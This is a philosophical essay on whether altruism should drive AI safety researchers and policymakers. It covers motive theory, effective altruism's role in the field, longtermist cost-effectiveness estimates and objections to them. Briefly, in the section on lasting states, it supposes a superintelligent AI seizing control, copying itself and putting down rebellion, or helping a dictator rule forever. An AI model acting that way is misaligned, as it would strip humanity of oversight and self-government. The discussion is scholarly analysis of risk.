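# Whether altruistic motivation should shape the conduct of AI safety researchers and policymakers

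## What altruistic motivation is and what it could change

Altruistic motivation is the wish to benefit others for their own sake. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, give it as their reason for doing the work, as do some of the officials and advisers who make AI policy. Others in the same jobs want the pay or status, fear for their own lives, or regard the work as a duty. AI safety is partly concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most of the people who would lose something in such an event are not yet born, so they cannot hire researchers or vote. This is the main reason people think altruism might matter more here than in most lines of work. People disagree about whether it does, and about how much of a researcher's or official's conduct it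 should govern.

### Ultimate goals

*Four Motives for Community Involvement* (Batson, Ahmad and Tsang, 2002) defines each motive, including altruism, by its ultimate goal, the state of affairs that a person seeks for its own sake. In one of its examples, an executive supports a plan for bicycle paths to improve his public image. The paths are only an instrumental goal for him, so he is likely to drop them if he finds a cheaper way to improve his image. Commuters who help build the same paths because they want a safe ride to work may also save a green space that the whole town enjoys, but that was not their goal. Neither the executive nor the commuters act from altruism, even though the town benefits from what they do.

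For the same reason, a useful career in AI safety does not show that the researcher was an altruist, even if it involved sacrifice. Batson and colleagues distinguish altruism from self-sacrifice, which concerns what the helper loses, not what anyone else gains. A researcher may take a large pay cut to help other people, or to win the admiration of peers who value such sacrifices.

Batson and colleagues distinguish four motives for serving a common good, and a single team that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities could include people with each of them. One tester wants her salary, or wants not to die in a catastrophe. Either way, her ultimate goal is her own welfare, so her motive is egoism. A second tester does the work for the sake of his small daughter, which is altruism in the strict sense because his ultimate goal is another individual's welfare. A third wants humanity as a whole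 to be safe. Batson and colleagues call this collectivism because it aims to benefit a group, though people discussing AI usually call it altruism too. A fourth believes that anyone who sees a danger has an obligation to report it, and is motivated by principlism, the desire to uphold a moral principle.

People easily confuse duty with altruism because the two so often lead to the same act. Suppose the tester learns that a report she has promised to file will help nobody. She still has a reason to file it if she cares about keeping her obligations, but not if she cared only about the people it was meant to protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* treats the desire to do one's moral duty as neither self-interested nor altruistic. It also describes the desire to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering, which the philosopher Stephen Stich and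 his co-authors find hard to classify. An AI safety researcher may have a similar desire, wanting the world to be safe and also wanting to be the person who made it so.

Thomas Hobbes thought that every voluntary act aims at the agent's own good. If he was right, nobody can have altruistic motivation, and a company that wants careful researchers must give them self-interested reasons to be careful. Batson has argued the opposite for decades. He hypothesizes in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) that empathic concern, the sympathy or tenderness people feel for someone in need, produces a desire for that person's welfare as an end in itself. He and his colleagues call the evidence for such a motive strong, but the debate with Hobbes's successors continues.

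### Whose good

Batson and colleagues write that people feel empathic concern most readily for friends, relatives, people similar to themselves and people in their care, and that it fades with time. The researchers doubt that anyone can feel it for an abstract category such as the elderly or the homeless, and people who will be alive in 2300 are an even more abstract category.

It matters whether a researcher cares about particular people, about everyone now alive, or about future generations as well, because these concerns can conflict. Batson and colleagues describe experiments in which participants who felt empathy for one member of a group gave that person more of the group's scarce resources, to the detriment of the group. A research manager who keeps a struggling friend on a critical project similarly favors one person at the group's expense. Concern for everyone alive can also conflict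 with concern for those who come later. Suppose faster AI development would cure diseases sooner but slightly raise the chance of extinction. Someone who counts only present people may accept the trade, because many of them would otherwise die of those diseases. Giving future generations equal weight provides a much stronger reason to reject it, because extinction would mean losing them too.

Impartial altruism weighs everyone's interests equally, regardless of closeness, nationality or date of birth. Perhaps few people start with it. According to Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that his father's death in 2006 drives both his urgency about building beneficial AI and his warnings about its risks. His concern for one man has grown into a concern about a technology. Batson and colleagues see a similar widening in interviews with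 people who rescued Jews in Nazi Europe, many of whom were first concerned for someone they knew and later for justice in general.

Some concern for the long run is not altruistic. A person may fear extinction because she wants humanity to continue, in the way that she wants great paintings to survive, without thinking of anyone's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists preserving art and exploring space among the things that people can want as ends in themselves, without seeking their own good or anyone else's.

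### Mill's rescuer

Does the motive affect whether an act is right? John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), answered no. Someone who saves another person from drowning does what is morally right, Mill wrote, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment. Someone who betrays a friend's trust does wrong, even if he does it to serve another friend to whom he owes more. For Mill the motive tells us a good deal about the worth of the agent and nothing about the morality of the action. (Immanuel Kant had tied moral worth to acting from duty, which leaves the paid rescuer with none, and the merely kind one too.)

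J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, asked Mill whether a tyrant acts rightly when he saves an enemy who has jumped into the sea to escape him, if he does so in order to torture the man. Mill replied in a footnote that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in his act as well as his motive, because his rescue is the first step of an act far worse than leaving the man to drown. Mill held that the morality of an act depends entirely on the agent's intention, which is what he wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it, and it affects the morality of the act only if it changes the act. On this view, a safety test that a researcher runs well for a bonus is as right as the same test run equally well out of love for humanity.

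The qualification "where it makes no difference to the act" is important. When someone rescues a drowning man for a reward, the motive makes no difference to the act, but over a career it may make a great difference. Mill himself added that motives matter especially as signs of a lasting disposition that is likely to produce useful or harmful acts, and Robert Adams later built a theory on the usefulness of motives. Batson and colleagues explain why a motive helps to predict conduct. Behaviour that is only a means to a goal changes once the person reaches the goal or another route to it opens. Their example is a student who volunteers at a nursing home to improve her résumé. She achieves that goal on her first visit, so anyone who knows her motive has reason not to rely on her still volunteering next year.

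Motive matters even more when nobody can observe what people do, as is the case for much of the work in AI safety and policy. An employer can read about the tests a researcher ran without learning that she decided against an awkward follow-up. A minister sees the options in an adviser's memo but not the one the adviser left out. A researcher who wants the system to be safe has a reason to run the follow-up test even if no one will ever hear of it, whereas pay gives her that reason only if her employer can find out. This is an argument against relying on pay and reputation alone, but not for altruism in particular, because a researcher with a strong sense of duty would also run the test.

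Mill also thought that few people need to have the general good in mind. Most good acts benefit particular people, and the person acting need only consider them and the rights of anyone else affected. Only public benefactors, perhaps one person in a thousand, act in ways that affect society in general and so need to think habitually about its good. An executive who decides whether to release a model that millions of people will use, or an official who decides whether to allow the release, is surely among these exceptions, though an engineer who repairs the testing software may not be.

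### Three questions in one

Mill judged acts by one standard and people by another, and that leaves some practical matters open. Arguments about altruism in AI safety tend to run three of them together:

- Do the people who do this work have reason to care about others, including future people, for their own sake?
- Should employers and governments select people who do?
- Should that concern directly guide decisions at work, or should they rest on something else, such as a review procedure, an official's instructions or the law?

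Answering yes to one of these questions does not require answering yes to the others. For example, teachers have reason to care about their pupils, but a school that tried to hire teachers by how much they care would have trouble measuring it, and would still want them to grade exams by the marking scheme.

Suppose a researcher finds a cheap way to remove the safety training from AI models that anyone can download. If she publishes it, developers can fix the weakness in later models, but people who want an unrestrained model will also have the method, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. She has reason to care about the people such a model could hurt, and hardly anyone would deny this, at least for people now living.

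Her employer could agree and still decline to hire for the motive. In-Mind's *Altruism* warns that people often do not know their ultimate goals or will not reveal them, so asking them why they helped does not work, and an observer has to infer the goal from what they do. An interview question about caring for humanity would mostly pick out candidates who talk well about it. An employer also needs something that lasts, and Batson and colleagues treat motives as states that change with the situation.

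Suppose the laboratory has a review board. If the researcher bypasses the board and acts on her own estimate of what would help people most, nobody has the chance to point out an error beforehand. She may do better to submit the result and accept the board's decision, even if she disagrees with it. Her profession seems to favour review of this kind. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 researchers who had published at the leading AI conferences, reports that a strong majority supported review by machine-learning institutions before publication.

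One can therefore consistently hold that the researcher ought to care, that her employer should not try to select for caring, and that the board should decide. Someone who agrees that she ought to care and that the board should decide can still argue that the laboratory should look hard for people who would bring this to the board, since a board sees only what researchers bring to it.

Someone also has to want the board to exist. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile from The Information, Amodei pressed for "information hazard" review at OpenAI while the company still encouraged its staff to share their research openly, and he made much of his own team's code private. If concern for others moved him, it led him to change the procedure rather than settle a single case. But private code also protects a lead over rivals, and his behaviour alone cannot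 show which goal was ultimate.

### Effective altruism and the AI safety field

Many arguments about altruism in AI safety are specifically about effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. An AFP report in The Standard traces its roots to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, then people should also give up larger comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance should not matter. Singer's example concerns what people owe to strangers rather than whether their motives for helping matter, which is the subject of Mill's drowning man example.

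In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to give at least a tenth of their income to fighting global poverty. The movement took up AI through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, or in its strong form the chief one. Singer had argued that physical distance does not weaken our duty to help others, and longtermists extend his argument to distance in time. They consider an existential catastrophe uniquely bad because it would take away everything that might have come afterwards, and many of them saw AI as a possible cause. The movement also shared members and ideas with the rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned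 since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

The effective altruism (EA) movement also brought money and people into the field. The grant-maker Effective Altruism Funds gave money to AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected the movement of influencing the survey's questions. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was once the public face of EA, invested early in Anthropic. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the movement has also influenced staff, especially those who work on safety, at OpenAI and other companies. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*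 (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) credits EA with heavily influencing the direction of the whole field.

EA has influenced AI safety, but most researchers in the field probably don't belong to the movement. Roytburg and Miller searched the papers of twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 and counted 9,634 authors whose work matched their safety keywords and none of their AI ethics keywords. Keywords don't show motives, but it would be surprising if most of so large a group belonged to one movement. EA also has other interests. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement now puts the most emphasis on AI safety, but that global health and development has for many years received much more of the money.

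Many people close to EA also say they are not part of it. Amodei is one of them, though Karnofsky is his former roommate and is married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), an article about a memo against EA that was going round the White House, quotes Daniela Amodei as saying "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, calls EA "not a theme of the organization." One need not take these statements entirely at face value, because people may disown an unpopular label while keeping most of the beliefs that go with it, and EA's reputation suffered badly from the 2022 collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, and his conviction for fraud.

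Even an honest answer about whether someone belongs to EA would reveal little about whether they are altruistic. Bankman-Fried championed EA and said that he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, but a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Amodei rejects the label, yet he wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a passage highlighted in NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. People who pledge money have not necessarily given it yet, and they can give for more than one reason. Batson and colleagues, for example, class as an egoist a philanthropist who endows a hospital for recognition and a form of immortality.

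## The argument from the size of the future

The most ambitious argument for altruism in AI safety begins with the number of people who could live after us. In outline:

1. If humanity avoids catastrophe, far more people may live in the future than are alive now.
2. Their interests count as much as anyone else's.
3. Choices that people make today about AI can affect whether future people exist and how well they live.
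4. So anyone who makes such choices has strong reason to act for the sake of future people.

This argument gives people a reason to act in certain ways. It may not give them a reason to have a particular motive, since people can do the same act from different motives, as when Mill's rescuer saves a drowning man for the reward. There are also several objections to the reason for acting, and if that reason fails, it cannot support a motive either.

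### Delay and extinction

An early version of the argument is Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support ten billion people. Each century of delay in settling them would then mean the loss of 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could run conscious minds, he estimated the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

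Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use one for a billion years, it would lose 1% of that time by starting ten million years late. An extra 1% chance of extinction is an equal expected loss, because it is a 1% chance of losing everything. He therefore judged that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The delays that anyone could realistically cause last years or decades.

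Bostrom addressed utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, but he thought many other people should agree. Someone who values friendship, noble character or art will reach the same conclusion if she gives each good life full weight, no matter how many others there are or when it is lived.

### What $100 buys

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares giving to AI safety with giving to one of the best charities for people alive now. The benchmark is malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

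Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future people, an average over possible futures weighted by probability. The lowest, 100 trillion (10¹⁴), is the number of people who would live if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion people per century. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) reach the same number from a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill consider even 10²⁴ a cautious estimate, because a small chance of settling other stars outweighs everything else in the average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people to this average.

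Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century is at least 0.1%. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these estimates imply that the spending would cut the risk by at least 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million donations of $100, so each donation would cut the risk by one in a trillion. With 10¹⁴ people at stake, that saves 100 lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as the same donation would save if spent on bed nets.

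Their results for other risks are less striking. The table gives expected lives saved per $100, which for nets is 0.025:

| Expected future people | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

On the lowest estimate of the number of future lives, only AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bed nets, and it is also the cause with the least evidence behind its numbers. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, a cautious reading of surveys in which experts tended to put it between 1% and 10%. Their estimate that a billion dollars would prevent 1% of such catastrophes is their own judgement. If a sceptic sets both the risk and the share prevented at 0.001%, $100 saves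 only 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on nets. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination unreasonable but accept that others may disagree.

The result also depends on how much others already spend. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Spending on AI safety is nowhere near that level, but it has grown, and the next researcher probably adds less than the first few did. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave a gap between it and more expansive forms. Doubts about the danger itself would also weaken the case. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points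 out that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better causes.

### How long the benefit lasts

A law passed this year may make no difference in a thousand years, because so much else will have happened by then. Greaves and MacAskill call this general worry the washing-out hypothesis. They cite Christian Tarsney's point that the worry is partly about knowledge, because more distant effects are harder to foresee.

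Greaves and colleagues reply that some states of the world last. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such lasting state, and a world controlled by a superintelligent AI may be another, because the AI could copy itself indefinitely and put down any rebellion.

Survival is less permanent, since humanity may survive the arrival of advanced AI and still die out later. The philosopher David Thorstad, co-editor of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), has argued for corrections of this kind to the arithmetic. If every century after this one carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity lasts about ten more centuries on average. With ten billion people in each, preventing an AI catastrophe protects about 10¹¹ future people instead of 10¹⁴, and $100 saves 0.1 lives, which is four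 times as many as nets save instead of 4,000 times. If the risk is 50% per century, $100 saves 0.02 lives, and nets save slightly more. For 10¹⁴ people to live on Earth, the risk would have to average about one in 10,000 per century.

So anyone who thinks that the future is vast and the present very dangerous must also expect the danger to fall sharply. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests one way it might, which is that a superintelligence that shares our aims could help to prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. Even a 1% chance that the risk drops to one in 10,000 adds 10¹² to the expected number of future people, which is enough for $100 to save one life. That still saves 40 times as many lives per dollar as the nets, but the estimate rests on a guess about centuries for which we have no data.

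### Small chances and unknown effects

At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, a donor who gives $10,000 to AI safety has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. The money will almost certainly make no difference, while the same sum spent on bed nets would save two or three people. Greaves and MacAskill give a starker example, a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, yet it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. They consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

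They have two replies. First, refusing such gambles also has strange consequences, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown. Suppose someone with a guaranteed benefit is offered a series of trades, each of which makes the odds very slightly worse and the prize much larger. Accepting every trade leads to the wild gamble, so anyone who refuses that gamble must at some point turn down an enormously better prize because of a minute drop in the odds. Second, the odds for a whole society are not so small. A cyclist who rides 35 miles runs a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They estimate that a billion dollars of safety spending has ten times that chance of averting a catastrophe.

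A researcher's chance of making the difference falls somewhere between the donor's and society's. If her salary and computing cost $10 million over a career, her chance at the same rate is one in ten million. That is about the risk of dying on a bicycle ride of three and a half miles, and some people also wear a helmet to reduce that risk. It does not seem fanatical to choose a career on such odds, though she will probably never see any sign that her choice mattered.

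Cluelessness about the long-run effects of our actions is a different problem. Even a shopping trip changes who meets whom, and eventually who is born, but we have no idea whether for better or worse, so these effects cancel out in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill think that safety research differs because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to suppose it is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They find it harder to deal with the case of someone in the Middle Ages who cared about the far future. That person might have decided to spread Christianity, by force if necessary, and would probably never have thought of promoting science. They answer that people can only act on the considerations they know of, while leaving some probability for those they have missed.

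That may show that the medieval longtermist was rational, but he still harmed the people he attacked. AI researchers could make a similar mistake. A method that makes a model more obedient also makes it easier to sell, and so may speed up the race to build more powerful models. A researcher who wants to help future people has to estimate the size of that effect, and caring about them does not make her estimate more accurate.

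### People who may never exist

Longtermists need the premise that people's interests count equally no matter when they live. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener calculates that if a benefit next year counts for even slightly less than the same benefit this year, say 99.99% as much, then our interests count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people a million years from now.

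Few philosophers think that time alone can justify such a discount. Riedener imagines that the universe freezes at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. You would still have as much reason to buy a present for your partner's birthday the next day. Andreas Mogensen has suggested that a generation might care less about later ones because it is less closely related to them, just as people are less closely related to their great-grandchildren than to their grandchildren. Riedener replies that our descendants can never be less related to us than strangers are, and that we should care considerably about strangers too.

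The person-affecting view is harder to answer. It holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. If humanity dies out, those who would have lived later never exist, so none of them is worse off. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, notes that it is controversial whether adding good lives has value in itself. Greaves and MacAskill therefore also argue that we may be able to improve the lives of a large population that will exist either way. An AI could seize power, or help a dictator hold it forever, without ending civilisation. Vast numbers of people or conscious AIs might live under that regime, and safety work could affect how well they live.

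But our choices also affect which people are born. If a safer AI policy leads different couples to meet, the people who enjoy the better future are not the ones who would have suffered in the worse one. On the narrowest person-affecting views, the policy has not benefited them. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who is born, and governments clearly ought to limit the damage of climate change to later generations. Most people would agree with them about climate, so this seems a good answer to the narrowest views. But it does not show that the absence of people who would otherwise have been born makes extinction bad.

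Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how much depends on this by counting only people who already exist. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom estimates that they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If people could expect only 60 years afterwards, the limit would be 33%. These limits apply to a choice between launching at once and never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, a delay is often better in his models, though usually one of less than ten years.

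Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age first. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he apparently replied that he would not endorse the view all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still takes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

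### Duty and its cost

Greaves and MacAskill argue that people should be longtermists even if they believe that morality forbids some acts whatever their results and leaves them free to pursue their own projects. Their thesis, deontic strong longtermism, is that in the most important decisions people face today, they ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. It rests on the claim that one ought to do something close to the best one can when the stakes are very high, no serious prohibition applies, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Greaves and MacAskill think that choosing a career or a charity usually meets these conditions.

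Greaves and colleagues explain the idea with an example about a pond. If a child asks you to wade in to fetch her football, you may refuse in order to keep your clothes dry, even if her joy would outweigh your annoyance. If she is drowning, as in Singer's example, you must go in. They think that longtermist projects resemble the drowning case because so much is at stake and the sacrifice is so small.

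The comparison leaves out that money given to AI safety does not go to malaria nets, so the longtermist donor is more like someone who leaves one child in the water for a tiny chance of saving a great many others. Greaves and MacAskill partly concede this. They point out that a Briton in the Second World War could have a duty to fight even though his fighting would hardly help any particular person. But they accept that fighting does not require him to give up a chance to save identified people, and that this may be a relevant difference.

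One might also object that longtermism demands too much. Greaves and MacAskill refer to Mogensen for a discussion of this objection, and themselves reply only that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, few people in rich countries are anywhere near it. For some AI researchers the sacrifice is small. In one of their examples, a graduate named Adam trains as an AI safety researcher instead of a development economist, so he gives up one worthwhile career for another. An engineer who has to risk her job and her shares in the company to oppose a release gives up much more, and the argument that the sacrifice is small does not obviously apply to her. The size of the future does not justify atrocities either. Greaves and MacAskill think that some acts, such as torture, may always be wrong, and that some innocent alternative would almost always do about as much good.

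### From reasons to motives

Even if some form of the argument survives these objections, and a researcher has strong reason to do what benefits future people, she might still do it only because her employer pays her.

One way to close the gap is to look at her reason. If she should run a test because it protects people who are not yet born, anyone who understands this and acts on it is acting for the sake of those people. Altruistic motivation is then a fitting response to the facts, and someone who runs the test only for a bonus has missed its point. But people can do a job well while missing its point, so this does not show that AI safety would suffer if nobody had altruistic motives.

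The best support is practical, because future people cannot vote, hire researchers or sue a careless company. A carmaker that sells dangerous cars loses customers and has to pay damages. After an extinction there would be no customers left to lose and no court to award damages, so these threats give a company little reason to be careful beforehand. Elections do not make up for this. According to another reply in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might be born in later millennia, and care relatively little about people in other countries.

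Extinction would kill the researcher too, so self-interest gives her some reason for caution, but it can lead her to a different decision than altruism would. Suppose a company could launch a superintelligence now with a 10% risk of killing everyone, or wait a year and cut the risk to 9%. An altruist who accepts Bostrom's 2003 argument will wait. A selfish person with a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches the average life expectancy in Bostrom's later model, should want the company to launch now. Waiting would make the launch one percentage point safer but give her a 2.5% chance of dying before it. A selfish, healthy 25-year-old, whose risk of dying is under 0.1% a year, should want the company to wait.

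In Mill's terms, the motive here makes a difference to the act. But an altruist who counts only people now alive would also launch, given the same averages, so wanting to help others is not enough to secure the extra year.

Inspectors also cannot easily make up for a missing motive, since they never see the follow-up test that a researcher decided not to run. These points support having people in AI safety whose motives take future people into account, though a strong sense of duty to posterity might do as well as altruism. If enough of the risk falls on people now alive, ordinary concern for them might be enough in practice. Strongly motivated people can also undermine their own aims. And people cannot start to care about those in the distant future just because an argument shows that caring would be useful. Some philosophers doubt that we can care about them in the right way at all.

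### Alienation from the far future

Riedener grants longtermists a good deal, including their views on small probabilities and on the value of creating people, but he rejects the premise that we should care as much about people in the distant future as about our contemporaries. He argues that doing so would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful.

He assumes an objective list theory of welfare, on which a life goes well at least partly because it contains things such as friendship, achievement and virtue, and not only because it is pleasant or satisfies the person's desires. He also assumes that if people exist in the far future, their lives will be radically different from ours in ways we cannot predict.

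Riedener explains authenticity with the example of Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne. She took it up through a former partner, finds the meditation tedious and does not really understand the philosophy. Riedener says her life is inauthentic because she has organised it around something whose value she does not appreciate. Appreciating a value means responding to whatever makes the thing valuable, which is why someone who has lost her sense of taste cannot appreciate a soup. Our descendants may sense magnetic fields and enjoy what he calls "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around the audience. We could not appreciate schmusic, and we do not even know which goods our descendants will have, so we can only want their lives to go well, whatever that involves.

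Riedener's argument about meaning starts from Egan, a sperm donor whose daughter Imani grows up with her mother, Djamila. Imani has a very good life, and Egan claims that it gives his life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. Riedener thinks Egan is wrong, even if both parents were equally necessary. Imani's friendships and her love of the accordion reflect Djamila's attention and values, whereas Egan's contribution to them was mostly accidental. On Riedener's account, good results add meaning to a life to the extent that they express who the person is. Someone who funds AI safety today, and so helps bring about a marvellous life in a million years, is in much the same position as Egan.

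A longtermist may reply that even if we gave people in the far future 100,000 times less weight, there could be enough of them to outweigh everyone alive. Riedener answers that authenticity and meaning do not work like a discount rate. He describes Kaya, a rising politician in Eritrea who is devoted to improving the country's schools. If she let longtermist calculations settle her job, her votes and her spare time, and used the good of living people only to break ties, she would lose touch with everything whose value she understands. Riedener thinks that morality cannot demand that she live this way, and that she does not have most reason to. He holds that at some point, in some contexts, contemporaries come first however many future people are at stake.

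Longtermists can also reject Riedener's assumptions. If welfare is pleasure, we can want people in a million years to enjoy their lives without knowing what they will enjoy, and Riedener admits that his case would then be weaker. Longtermists can also accept that welfare consists of a list of objective goods but deny that the list will change so much. Nobody in the Stone Age could have imagined a video call, but people then wanted company as we do, and our descendants will presumably still need safety and companionship in some form. Riedener anticipates part of this reply, arguing that someone who finds Schönberg unnerving and promotes his music only because it is art still seems inauthentic, even if she loves other art.

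The Schönberg example works best for people who try to promote particular goods. Most AI safety work tries to prevent disasters, and one can appreciate how bad a disaster is without knowing what its victims would otherwise have done. A midwife who saves a newborn doesn't know whether the child will love music, and nobody would call her concern inauthentic. Riedener's argument about meaning is less vulnerable to this reply, because the details of a life in a million years will have almost nothing to do with the character of the person who made it possible.

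One could raise this worry without either of his assumptions. A mother might follow every step of the argument that her son's interests matter no more than those of a stranger living a million years from now, and still not be moved by it. If moral reasons have to connect with what a person already cares about, a fully impartial morality may fail to motivate the people it applies to. This objection applies to any such morality, including Singer's argument about distant strangers. It gives people a reason not to live by impartial morality alone, but it does not show that future people matter less.

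Neither version gives anyone much reason to leave AI safety. Riedener himself thinks that the United States should spend more on it, as well as helping Ukraine, and that we should all do much more for the long-term future. A catastrophe within a few decades would also kill people whose lives a researcher understands, perhaps including her own children, and a test she designed to prevent it would express her talents and concerns as directly as Kaya's schools express Kaya's. Riedener's objection does apply to a researcher who regards those people as negligible beside the trillions who might follow, but she could meet it by changing that attitude while keeping her job.

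## The view that self-interest and ordinary concern are enough

On this view, self-interest and love for friends and family give people enough reason to make AI safe, so they can leave disputes about tiny probabilities and unborn generations to philosophers. If AI could kill everyone within the next twenty years, a researcher who cares only about herself already has a reason to prevent it, and a parent has a stronger one.

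### A danger within one lifetime

The pseudonymous forum writer AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, made this case by estimating his own risk of dying within 30 years. He was 23 and lived in Britain. He estimated a 3.7% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in that time and a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else. By those estimates, if he does die within 30 years, there is about a 41% chance that AI will be the cause. He thought talk of longtermism hid how much the problem matters to people alive today.

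The 3.7% depends on other people's forecasts. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist copied the estimated timing of advanced AI from a spreadsheet by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A reader who doubts that such systems are dangerous will get a much smaller number. One commenter questioned the arithmetic, though the author replied that correcting it would change little.

Olle Häggström (2024) argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that "long-term" is an outdated label for the danger from AI. Writers often use the word to separate AI safety from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. In 2020, Cotra's median estimate put the decisive breakthrough three decades away. By 2024 many forecasts were in single-digit years, and Häggström thought it confusing to call something long-term if leading experts expect that it may happen this decade. He also has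 a personal interest. In his 2026 essay Häggström, then 58, worries about whether he will reach 65 or die in an AI catastrophe first.

A catastrophe can be called "long-term" because of its date or because of the future people whose loss would make it so bad. Häggström's objection concerns the date. If longtermists are right, a catastrophe in 2030 would still prevent trillions of future lives, but people don't need to count those lives to want to avoid the catastrophe.

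### What a government would pay

The same reasoning applies to public spending. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States should spend far more on preventing disasters even if future generations do not matter. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to rules on road safety and pollution.

The argument starts from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least five billion people, more than half the world's population. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, ten times the chance of dying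 in a car accident.

The rest of the calculation has four steps:

1. A package of measures against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. Agencies put a price on this with the value of a statistical life, which they work out from what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. At $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
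4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that comes to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which covers the cost of the package even if nobody else is counted.

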